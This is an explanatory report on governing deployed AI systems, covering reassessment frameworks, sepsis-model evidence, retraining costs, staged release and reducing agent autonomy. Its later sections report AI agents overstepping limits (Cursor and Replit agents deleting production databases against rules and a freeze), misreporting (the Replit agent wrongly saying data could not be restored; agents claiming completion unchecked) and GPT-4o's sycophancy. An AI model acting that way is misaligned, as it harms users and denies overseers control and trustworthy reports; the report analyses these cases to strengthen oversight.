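The hardest part of the case for continuing unchanged is comparing results with what would happen without the system. A high accuracy score doesn't provide that comparison. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing-related research, describes two ways to make it. In one study, hospital sites switched on a septic shock alert in random order, so sites still waiting served as the comparison. The main measure of early treatment was almost identical with and without the alert, at 39.0% and 38.9%. Another study compared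 otherwise similar patients whose risk scores fell just above and just below the threshold for an alert that called a nurse and a doctor to confer. That alert was associated with 10.4 percentage points fewer escalations in care, but the result applies only to patients near the threshold.

### The Council on Criminal Justice's test

The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026) sets out one of the most practical procedures for deciding whether to keep an existing system. The US think tank's task force of judges, police executives, technologists, civil rights advocates and others published it in March. It recommends formal reassessment at least once a year, the interval that the bank regulators dropped a few weeks later. A stricter rule makes sense where an error could lead to wrongful detention.

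An agency may already run dozens of systems that nobody has assessed. In its *Guidance for Deployed AI Systems*, the Council sorts them by urgency:

- **Assess immediately:** systems that influence detention, sentencing or release, that monitor individuals, or that have led to complaints, errors or legal challenges.
- **Assess soon:** systems that process sensitive personal data, may perform differently across demographic groups, have had significant updates, or are approaching contract renewal.
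- **Assess on a regular schedule:** administrative systems with limited effects on individuals, and documented systems with no known concerns.

The agency then assesses each system as though it were new. It writes down the problem the system was meant to solve, classifies the risks and opportunities, and checks the contract and safeguards for gaps. The Council's central question is "If this system were proposed today, would you approve it?" A reviewer needs evidence to answer yes, whereas a reviewer asked only whether anything has gone wrong could say no because nobody has looked.

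The assessment ends in one of four scenarios. In scenario A, the system passes with its current safeguards, and the agency records its findings and keeps monitoring. In scenario B, the system passes only with additional safeguards, so the agency lists them, sets a timetable and seeks contract changes if necessary. In scenario C, the agency would generally avoid the system if someone proposed it today. It looks for alternatives and plans a transition if it finds one. If there are none, it applies the strongest safeguards it can and cannot renew the contract without a leadership review. In scenario D, the use is prohibited and the agency stops it.

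Only scenario A amounts to continuing unchanged. Scenario C accounts for the harm that abruptly ending a system can do to the people who depend on it, but it also lets an agency keep a system it would reject today for as long as it believes no alternative exists. That condition is a much weaker safeguard if the agency considers only rival products as alternatives. Elsewhere in the framework, the Council suggests asking whether policy changes, training or more resources would solve the problem better than technology.

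The agency finishes by completing a decision record with its choice to continue, modify or discontinue the system, who approved this, any conditions or limitations, and the date of the next reassessment. Reduced autonomy has no separate category, so the agency would have to record it under "modify" or among the conditions. The reassessment date makes the approval temporary, provided that somebody acts on it. Agencies could strengthen the record by adding what will happen if the date passes without a reassessment. The Council has since published case studies that apply the framework to policing, public defence and corrections, but these illustrate the procedure and don't test whether it leads to better decisions.

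### A sepsis model that stayed in use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked its scores against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of these patients' 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019.

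In the 2021 validation, the model had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.63. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. With alerts set at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. The researchers also compared the model with ordinary care. It identified 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly with antibiotics, only 7% of all patients with sepsis.

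Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), co-author Karandeep Singh explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when clinicians intervened. He considered this definition imprecise and of little use to hospitals or patients, though he did not call Epic's analysis wrong. A model can look accurate on this definition by recognising patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis.

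Epic released a revised model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned the new version to its own patients. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original, and it did better at every site. False alarms remained common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

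Many hospitals nevertheless kept the original. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that, by Epic's count, 125 healthcare organisations used version 1 in May 2025 and 78 used version 2. They also cite a 2024 study in which version 1's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when researchers counted only scores from before treatment began.

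Despite these figures, some of the 125 organisations may have been right to continue. Version 1 did reasonably well at some sites, and *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan IHPI, describes a study of nine hospitals in which that version did worse where patients were sicker. A hospital could therefore have had good local results. But Wong, Currey and colleagues note that hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them locally, and for those hospitals the published evidence gave little reason for confidence. Long use also made testing harder. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions without showing clinicians the scores, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

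Evidence for the new version depends heavily on whether researchers score whole hospital stays or individual predictions. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested a version without local tuning on 31,951 hospital stays. Its AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one, when they used the usual method of judging it by the highest relevant score in each stay. The AUROC dropped to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when they judged its predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what clinicians experience. The AUROC fell to 0.53 when they simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as hospitals do to reduce the burden on staff.

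None of these three studies of version 2 measured whether patients fared better. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that Epic's model might improve outcomes. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced alerts. But it compared periods before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes, so the hospital may have begun to recognise milder cases. Hospitals have good reason to prefer version 2 to version 1, but they still lack good evidence that either version saves lives.

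### Why the refund agent does not yet qualify

Suppose the audit is the only evidence the retailer has. Most of the case for continuing is then missing.

| Part of the case | What the retailer has | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | A count of requests handled | Staff hours saved and changes in customers' waiting times |
| Errors within tolerance | 12 errors in 600, which fits a true rate of 1.1% to 3.5% | A larger audit with its whole interval below 1.5%, and a separate limit for serious errors |
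| Tested safeguards | No test results | Trial requests that try to break each limit, including fraudulent ones |
| Approved purpose | No check of current use | A comparison of recent requests with the job it approved |
| Named owner | No name on record | One person with authority to restrict or stop the agent |
| Comparison without the agent | No error rate for staff | A random share of requests handled by staff and audited in the same way |

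If staff would get 3% of payments wrong, compared with the agent's 2%, the agent prevents about 200 wrong payments a month, and the retailer might reasonably decide that its tolerance is too strict. If staff would get only 1% wrong, the agent makes about 200 more wrong payments a month than they would. An audit of 600 cases each from the agent and staff would probably be too small to distinguish 2% from 1%, so this comparison also needs a larger sample.

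If someone proposed the agent today with this evidence, a careful manager would ask for more testing or tighter limits before letting it pay without approval. Extending the audit to 3,000 payments would take another 400 hours, at ten minutes per payment. If the agent keeps its full authority in the meantime, someone at the retailer should explicitly accept the cost of its wrong payments and set a date when that authority ends.

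## When should a system be changed, and how is the change tested?

The audit showed how often the refund agent pays wrongly, but not why. Changing a system is the right decision when staff know the cause of a problem and can alter that cause. If the agent pays wrongly because the courier's delivery records are wrong, rewriting its instructions won't help.

### Finding the cause

Suppose staff trace each of the 12 wrong payments back to the original order. Seven were refunds for goods returned too late, which the agent paid because it was using an old copy of the returns policy. Three were for orders that had already been refunded, because the payment tool doesn't check for earlier refunds. The other two have nothing obvious in common.

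An engineer can test an explanation for an error by rerunning the failed request with one thing changed. Suppose an agent refunded a late return after reading an old policy. The engineer can give it the current policy and run the request several times, because the model's answers can vary randomly. If the agent refuses the refund each time, the old policy probably caused the error. Asking the model why it paid is a much weaker test, because its explanation can be plausible but false. Staff should also check late returns that the agent correctly refused. If it read the same old policy in those cases, the policy can't be the whole explanation.

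Twelve errors are enough to find a cause but too few to measure precisely what share of errors it accounts for. Here it accounts for seven of the 12, or 58%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 32% to 81%. The retailer can therefore be fairly sure that updating the policy will prevent some wrong payments, but it can't tell how many.

If nobody can find the cause, any change is a guess, so the retailer would do better to restrict the agent or return to an earlier version while the investigation continues. If the retailer can't fix the cause, for example because a supplier's model is too weak for the job, it may need to switch models.

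### Matching the remedy to the cause

| What staff find | Remedy | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Scores rank cases well, but the cut-off gives too many errors of one kind | Move the threshold | Whether the opposite error is now too common |
| Scores rank cases well, but the stated probabilities are too high or too low | Recalibrate | Whether the probabilities are right for each important group |
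| The right answers have changed, and recent confirmed outcomes exist | Retrain | Older kinds of case that the model used to get right |
| The instructions or reference documents are wrong or out of date | Rewrite the prompt or replace the documents | Other requests that the same text affects |
| A tool allows actions that the job never requires | Narrow the tool | Whether legitimate requests still go through |
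| Bad outputs share a recognisable feature | Add a filter | Good outputs it blocks and bad ones it misses |

The first two remedies take little work, but neither improves a model's ability to tell cases apart. Lowering a fraud model's threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest customers. Recalibration adjusts the scores to match observed fraud rates. If 20% of the payments scored at 10% turn out to be fraudulent, staff can correct that score, but the order of the cases usually stays the same.

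The refund agent needs two repairs. Replacing the old policy should deal with late returns. For duplicate refunds, the retailer could add an instruction never to pay twice, but the model might not always follow it. A payment tool that rejects a second refund for the same order will work whatever the model writes. Adding this check counts as a change because the agent can still complete every legitimate refund.

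Retraining takes more work and can introduce new faults. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a textbook chapter on AI systems that process personal data, describes two ways to retrain. An incremental update continues training the existing model on new data. This is faster but risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it had learned. Full retraining starts again, usually with a mixture of old and new data, and costs more. Many organisations retrain fully every month or year and make small updates in between if something is urgent. The chapter also suggests filtering out problematic inputs or outputs instead of retraining.

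### When retraining is worth its cost

A model that has become slightly less accurate may still be cheaper to keep than to retrain. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, express the choice as a total cost to minimise over several periods:

total cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in each period

Here α = c/(eN), where c is the cost of retraining once, e is the cost of one mistake and N is the number of predictions per period. The cost of retraining includes computing, collecting data and checking the new model.

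Suppose a fraud model checks 100,000 payments a month, a mistake costs $10 on average and retraining costs $20,000. Then α is $20,000/$1,000,000, or 0.02. Retraining pays for itself if the monthly reductions in the error rate add up to more than two percentage points before the next retraining. A reduction of half a point saves $5,000 a month, so it would have to last more than four months for retraining to pay for itself.

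Regol and colleagues also prove a limit on how many times retraining can be worthwhile. If training on one more period's data never changes the error rate by more than L, the best schedule over T periods has at most T − √(α/L) retrainings. With α at 0.02 and L at 0.001, the limit over five months is about 0.5, which is less than one, so the company shouldn't retrain at all.

Nobody knows the future error rates, so the researchers' method forecasts them, even for models that haven't been trained yet, from the record of earlier models. It then compares cautious estimates of the cost of retraining and the cost of waiting. The researchers tested the method on five real datasets and two artificial ones. The table gives average results for one of them, where the task was to predict whether electricity prices in New South Wales would rise or fall.

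| Method | Retrainings when costly (α = 0.9) | Total cost | Retrainings when cheap (α = 0.1) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain when a drift detector (ADWIN) signals | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| Forecast future error rates | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Best schedule with perfect knowledge of the future | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The drift detector triggered the same number of retrainings in both cases because it doesn't take cost into account. Across a range of retraining costs, the forecasting method did best on six of the seven datasets and came a close second on flight delays. Its total cost was 18% lower than the next-best method's for identifying animals in photographs, but only about 0.1% lower for spotting fake reviews.

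The method requires an estimate of α, although Regol and colleagues found that a wrong estimate did little harm. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) also weighs the cost of retraining against the cost of an outdated model. It points out that some organisations can't estimate the cost of mistakes because the effects are diffuse or disputed. It adds that asking when to retrain makes little sense for systems that update almost continuously, such as some advertising auctions. There, engineers instead decide how much the model should learn from each new observation.

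### Replaying past cases

Staff usually test a change first with a replay, running the old and new versions on the same stored cases, for which they already know the right answers. For the refund agent, they would disconnect the payment tool. They would also restore each order record to its state on the day of the request, because the agent might otherwise refuse a refund after seeing that the retailer later made one.

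The test cases should include the failures that prompted the change, along with many cases that the old version handled correctly. Engineers also need to set some cases aside until the end, because if they keep adjusting a prompt until it passes the same test, they may fit it to those particular cases.

Suppose the retailer replays 1,000 cases and deliberately includes many difficult ones, so that the error rate is much higher than the usual 2%:

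| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 905 | 15 |
| **Old version wrong** | 35 | 45 |

The old version got 920 cases right and the new one 940, a net gain of 20 cases, or two percentage points. Only the 50 cases on which one version was right and the other wrong help to show which version is better. If the two were equally good, about 25 of these should have gone each way. McNemar's test measures how far the result departs from that:

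(35 − 15)² ÷ (35 + 15) = 400 ÷ 50 = 8.0

If the versions were equally good, a statistic at least this large would arise by chance in about one in 200 tests (p ≈ 0.005). The 95% confidence interval for the gain is roughly 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points. Testing both versions on the same cases makes the comparison much more sensitive. If the retailer had found the same 92% and 94% in separate samples of 1,000 cases each, the p-value would have been about 0.08.

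Because the retailer chose difficult cases, it can't expect the same two-point gain in live use. It also can't base the release decision on the p-value alone, because McNemar's test gives every mistake equal weight. If the 35 repaired mistakes would have cost $40 each, fixing them saves $1,400, but a single serious error among the 15 new failures would cost $20,000.

Staff should therefore read all 15. If they are scattered and minor, release may be reasonable. If most concern gift returns, the new version may have made the service worse for one group of customers. If several involve the same false story about a missing parcel, fraudsters could repeat it thousands of times once they discover it works. Either pattern would justify blocking the release until engineers fix the fault and test the fix on new cases.

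### Shadow running, staged release and rollback

A replay can include only the kinds of request that the retailer has already received. In shadow running, both versions receive live requests, but the retailer records the new version's output without using it. If both versions make the same decision, they are both right or both wrong, so staff need to check only the disagreements to find out which is better. If the versions disagreed on 2% of requests, staff would check 400 a month instead of 20,000. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* also lists disagreement among the easily measured signs that a live model has become outdated.

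Shadow running can't show whether a new wording confuses customers or encourages them to argue, because no customer sees the new version's messages. To find that out, the retailer has to release the new version to a small share of customers, chosen at random so that they don't all have easy requests.

A small release can reveal obvious failures but not subtle ones. If the new version handled 1% of requests, it would receive 200 a month and make about four mistakes at a 2% error rate. By the rule of three, 200 cases without a serious error would be compatible with a serious-error rate of up to 1.5%. The retailer might therefore move from 1% to 10% and then to all requests, setting a minimum number of audited cases for each stage and deciding beforehand which results would stop the release.

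Rollback means returning to the earlier version. Engineers can only do this if they have saved the old prompt, documents, tool settings and filters together with the model version, and checked that the combination still runs. If the supplier withdraws the old model, the retailer can't return to it. Even a successful rollback doesn't recover money already paid, and it brings back the faults the change was meant to fix.

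Rolling back requires less evidence than making a change. The team needs good reason to think the new version is worse than the old one, but it doesn't need to know why.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

OpenAI rolled back an update in April 2025 before it had a firm explanation of what had gone wrong. On April 25, the company finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

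The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. It also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, one of the scores that determine which responses are encouraged in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

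Before release, the update generally did well in offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared questions, and people in a small user trial seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, rather than withhold it on the testers' impressions alone. It later called this the wrong decision.

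A larger trial might well have produced the same mistake, because people often like being flattered and the trial measured what they liked. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the document describing how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) he was concerned that a deployed model's goals differed so clearly from those the company wanted. A team preparing a release can guard against this kind of gap by checking that each written requirement has a test.

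OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days and concluded by Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt as a stopgap to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable.

Afterwards, OpenAI said that it would consider blocking a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when its measurements were imperfect and user trials looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, to let volunteers try some versions early, and to announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. Willison (2025), a software developer who had criticised OpenAI's first account as thin, compared the second to a good report on a service outage. The two accounts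 describe a failed release in unusual detail, but they come from the company itself, and its promises aren't evidence that the new process works.

### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

A medical device manufacturer generally needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, even if the change is well tested. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can get permission for specified changes when it first applies to sell the device, or later, by applying to add a plan.

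FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr, the manufacturer can then make each covered change without a new marketing application.

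FDA's December 2024 version has the same three parts and describes the testing in detail. A manufacturer should compare the changed device with both the original and the most recent version. Comparing it with the original helps protect against gradual decline, because ten updates could each cause a loss too small to matter but add up to a large one. The plan should set the pass criteria in advance and state that the manufacturer will not introduce a change that fails them. The manufacturer may retest if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. FDA also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria or a procedure for rolling back an update.

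One of FDA's invented examples is software that raises an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model and release the new version if it raises fewer false alarms and its ability to detect instability stays within a set margin of the original. If the model turns out to also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't advertise that ability without another submission.

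The manufacturer must also follow the testing method in its plan. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the plan, so it needs a new submission. The guidance isn't binding, but departing from an authorised plan would generally put the device in breach of US law, and FDA could seek to seize it or obtain a court order.

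Few manufacturers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and said that the barriers were still unknown. Some manufacturers may not have expected to make changes that would need a plan.

The rules for these plans are still developing. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of medical device regulators has finalised a document on how other agencies could adopt them. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that FDA's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 include final guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use and draft guidance on generative AI.

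The retailer could use the same idea without a regulator. It might let engineers replace the returns policy whenever the official text changes, as long as the new version passes a replay with no new serious errors and the old version remains available. Changes to the payment tool or the model would still require a production review.

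## How is a system's autonomy reduced and restored?

The refund agent will keep paying refunds at its old error rate until its new policy document and payment check pass their tests. Until then, the retailer can limit the damage by reducing the agent's autonomy. Staff choose which actions the agent may no longer take alone, block them, and record what evidence would justify restoring that authority.

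### Five levels, named after the user's role

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It describes five levels, each named after the user's role. For the refund agent, the users are the retailer's staff.

| Level | User's role | How user and agent divide the work | The refund agent at this level |
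|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request | A clerk handles the claim and asks the agent to summarise the order |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do parts of the work, and the user can take over at any time | The agent checks the order while the clerk contacts the courier |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for advice and preferences | The agent handles the claim but asks a clerk whether a photo shows real damage |
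| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or an action needs approval | The agent decides every claim, and a clerk approves large payments |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read its logs and switch it off | The agent pays every claim, and staff audit a sample later |

The refund agent now works at roughly level 5. If staff had to approve refunds above $100, it would work at level 4 for those and stay at level 5 for the rest.

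Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They illustrate this with one agent at all five levels of autonomy, keeping its model and tools the same. At every level, the user asks for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy. At level 1, the user chooses what to read and the agent suggests search terms. At level 5, the agent delivers a finished report with its own data analysis. A very capable agent can therefore work under close supervision, and a weaker one can work alone on a simple task. So an organisation doesn't have to grant a system more authority because it did well on a test, and it can withdraw authority without first finding a better model.

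Autonomy is harder to separate from capability if the agent itself has to decide when to ask for approval, because it must be able to recognise which of its actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not do this reliably. If the payment server instead holds every refund above $100 for approval, the check doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out intended actions. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, even if it runs unsupervised all day. In their terms, taking away a tool reduces agency but not autonomy. A production review needs a broader definition of autonomy, because removing a tool and adding an approval rule can both leave a person to do part of the job.

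Feng and colleagues suggest measuring how much supervision an agent needs by running it on test tasks without help, then gradually adding user involvement until its results reach a set standard. They only sketch this method, but the retailer could try it on stored cases before deciding how far to reduce its agent's autonomy.

### Ways to narrow what a system does alone

Approval is the best-known limit, but there are others, and each leaves a different gap.

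| Limit | For the refund agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before acting | A clerk approves each refund above $100 | The clerk misses an error, or the error is in a smaller refund |
| Fewer tools or permissions | The agent can no longer change a customer's bank details | The agent misuses a tool it still has |
| Lower spending limits | The server stops paying once the day's total reaches a set amount | Many small errors stay below the limit |
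| Reversible actions only | Payments leave the next morning, so staff can cancel them overnight | Nobody notices the error in time |
| Fewer task types | The agent drafts decisions on gift returns but doesn't pay them | The agent mistakes a gift return for an ordinary one |
| Shorter unattended runs | The agent stops after 500 payments until someone has checked a sample | The harm happens within a single run |

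The limits work better in combination. If the retailer only caps each payment at $100, a fraudster could still take $20,000 in 200 payments, so the retailer also needs to cap the total. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes AI agents that repair faults in a major cloud provider's network under several limits at once. Software saves a device's settings before an agent changes them, restricts how many devices the agents can affect at the same time, and passes an action to a person if its predicted effects are too wide.

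A limit should also match the way the harm arises. Seven of the refund agent's 12 known errors involved late returns, which can be for any amount. Requiring approval for every return after the deadline would target them much better than a $100 threshold. The $100 threshold is more useful against errors whose cause nobody knows yet, because it limits how much each one can cost.

Restricting the types of task an agent can decide on its own reduces its autonomy only if the agent still drafts a decision for the restricted types. If gift returns go straight to staff without a draft, the retailer has paused that function.

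### Enforced limits and written instructions

The retailer could write "ask before paying more than $100" in the agent's prompt, or it could program the payment server to reject larger payments. The model will probably follow the instruction most of the time, but if it doesn't, nothing stops the payment. The server checks every payment, whatever the model has read or written. Two incidents in which databases were deleted show how much this difference can matter.

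The first belonged to PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, described the loss in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The deletion happened on April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it had a problem with its login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and used an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, which Cursor had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete live data.

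The agent's instructions included written rules against destructive commands. The rule it quoted afterwards concerned commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, so it did not literally cover deleting a storage volume. Written rules can therefore fail because the model does not follow them or because the people who wrote them did not foresee the action. Crane concluded, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

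Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side and confirms the most important facts. The token gave access to the whole account. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same request sent directly by software took effect immediately.

The two accounts disagree about the rest. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted, whereas Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but Railway had not made the choice obvious. About 30 hours after the deletion, Crane also believed that the newest usable backup was three months old. Railway kept separate disaster backups, and it later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. By then, Crane had spent a day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

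Railway now also applies the 48-hour delay to deletions requested by software. Railway enforces this limit, so it works even if the agent has misunderstood its task. Abdelwahab also recommends that agents connect through a newer service with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. Abdelwahab's claim that an agent can't "go rogue" there is too strong, because the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's safer routes by using an old token.

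An organisation that reduces an agent's autonomy has to revoke its old access as well as set new limits. Stray credentials are common enough to be worth searching for. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) examined 45 real coding-agent sessions and found text resembling passwords or tokens in the logs of 16.

The second database belonged to SaaStr, a community for software businesses, whose founder Jason Lemkin was building an app on Replit in July 2025. By SaaStr's account, Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes, with eleven warnings in capital letters, but it deleted records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the app was a demonstration with real data, and that Replit was using one database for previews, tests and the live app.

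In response, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate development and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent could only plan (Fortune, 2025). In a post quoted by The Stack, Masad said separating the databases would prevent such deletions "categorically".

The current documentation supports much of that claim. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can read a copy of the live database but can't modify the database itself. It can still change the structure of the development database, for example by deleting a column, and that change reaches the live database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so protection against this kind of deletion depends on someone reading the warning. Replit also explains how to recognise older apps that may still use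 one database for both development and production.

The planning mode is harder to assess. Replit (2025) introduced it that September, and *Plan mode* describes a switch that lets users discuss a project without altering its code or data. Elsewhere in its documentation, Replit tells users to ask for a plan in plain language, "without a separate mode". If planning depends only on such a request, it is another instruction, and instructions failed in July 2025. Replit does not explain in either place whether software blocks changes while the agent plans. SaaStr welcomed the idea but doubted that the mode would enforce a freeze.

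### Published rules for moving between levels

Once an organisation can enforce limits on a system, it needs rules for tightening and relaxing them. Malik describes such rules for network repair, and three other works propose them for different settings. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) is for teams that delegate office or software work to AI. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes an agent that learns how one professional works. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026) covers robots in places such as care homes.

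| Rules | Authority covers | Promotion requires | Demotion follows | Evidence for the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bara | One type of task | 3, 5 and then 8 work cycles at successive levels, with few errors and no critical one | A critical error, two cycles with too many errors, or too few reviewers | An invented example |
| Weber and Taneja | One skill | Fewer corrections than three periods earlier, a low current rate, and a person's recorded approval | Too many corrections or too many unfamiliar inputs | A small pilot that did not test them |
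| Malik | One category of fault | Good results on several measures for a minimum period | Too many failures in that category, or a spike across all categories | Live use, without a separate test of the rules |
| Eide and Holt | One robot doing one type of task at one site | 400 supervised hours with at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, among other conditions | Any failure to keep meeting the conditions | None yet; the rules are a proposal |

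All four limit a system's authority to the kind of work in which it was earned. A good record on ordinary returns would not let the refund agent handle gift returns alone. Eide and Holt go furthest by also limiting authority to the setting, so a robot that has earned it in a care home would have to start again in a private house.

In most of these rules, promotion is slower than demotion. Bara lets any team member trigger a demotion without formal approval, and in the other three sets of rules demotion is automatic. Weber and Taneja never let a system promote itself. This makes sense when a mistaken demotion wastes some staff time and a mistaken promotion could harm customers. It makes less sense where delay is dangerous, for example if a network fault is spreading and the agent has to wait for an engineer.

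Good performance does not always lead to more authority. Under Bara's rules, a person reviews every output if an error could cause serious legal, financial or physical harm, however well the AI has performed. Eide and Holt likewise require live supervision whenever a robot physically assists someone.

Bara's cycles measure time, which is a poor substitute for the number of cases. In the invented example, a team works in two-week cycles, so moving from the lowest level to the highest would take at least 32 weeks. But the team asks its AI for only three software interfaces per cycle, so the five perfect cycles needed for promotion from the second level to the third would produce 15 interfaces. Even if all 15 were correct, the true error rate could still be about 18%. Bara calls the thresholds reasoned estimates that still need testing.

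Weber and Taneja base promotion mainly on the correction rate, the share of outputs that a person had to correct. To be promoted, an agent needs a rate that is below a fixed limit and lower than it was three periods earlier. Taken literally, this rule excludes an agent with no corrections in either period, because zero is not lower than zero. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low rate may also reflect careless reviewers.

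The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each comparison, with one AI model writing answers and another scoring them from 0 to 1. When the topics shifted, the score for giving a clear and realistic next step fell to 0.77, and a different way of generating answers raised it to 0.905. No skill moved up or down a level in the pilot, so the results don't show whether the promotion rules work.

Malik's rules arguably have the most practical support because they are part of a system in live use. For familiar types of fault, the agents resolved more than 90% of incidents without a person. They acted unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of these actions visibly affected customers. However, Malik works in Microsoft's Azure networking division and is describing that division's own technology, and doesn't give the number of incidents or the thresholds. The results also depend on the saved settings,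 automatic rollback and other safeguards, so they can't show how much the demotion rules contributed.

Whichever rule an organisation adopts, it shouldn't count an agent's own reports as successes. Khan and Kumar K S looked at 322 tasks that coding agents had marked complete after editing files. In 186 (58%), they found no check between the edit and the claim of completion. Much of that work may have been correct, but nobody could tell from the agent's report.

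### What 400 hours can prove

Eide and Holt's promotion rule is precise enough to check. A robot passes with one intervention in 400 hours, which is exactly 0.25 per 100 hours. Suppose that interventions occur independently and at a constant rate, and let m be the number to expect in 400 hours. The chance of seeing no more than one is then:

P(0 or 1) = e⁻ᵐ × (1 + m)

This chance falls to 5% when m is about 4.74, or 1.2 interventions per 100 hours. One intervention in 400 hours is therefore compatible, at a one-sided 95% limit, with a true rate almost five times the rate that the rule allows. The same formula gives the chance that robots of different quality would pass:

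| True interventions per 100 hours | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.3% |

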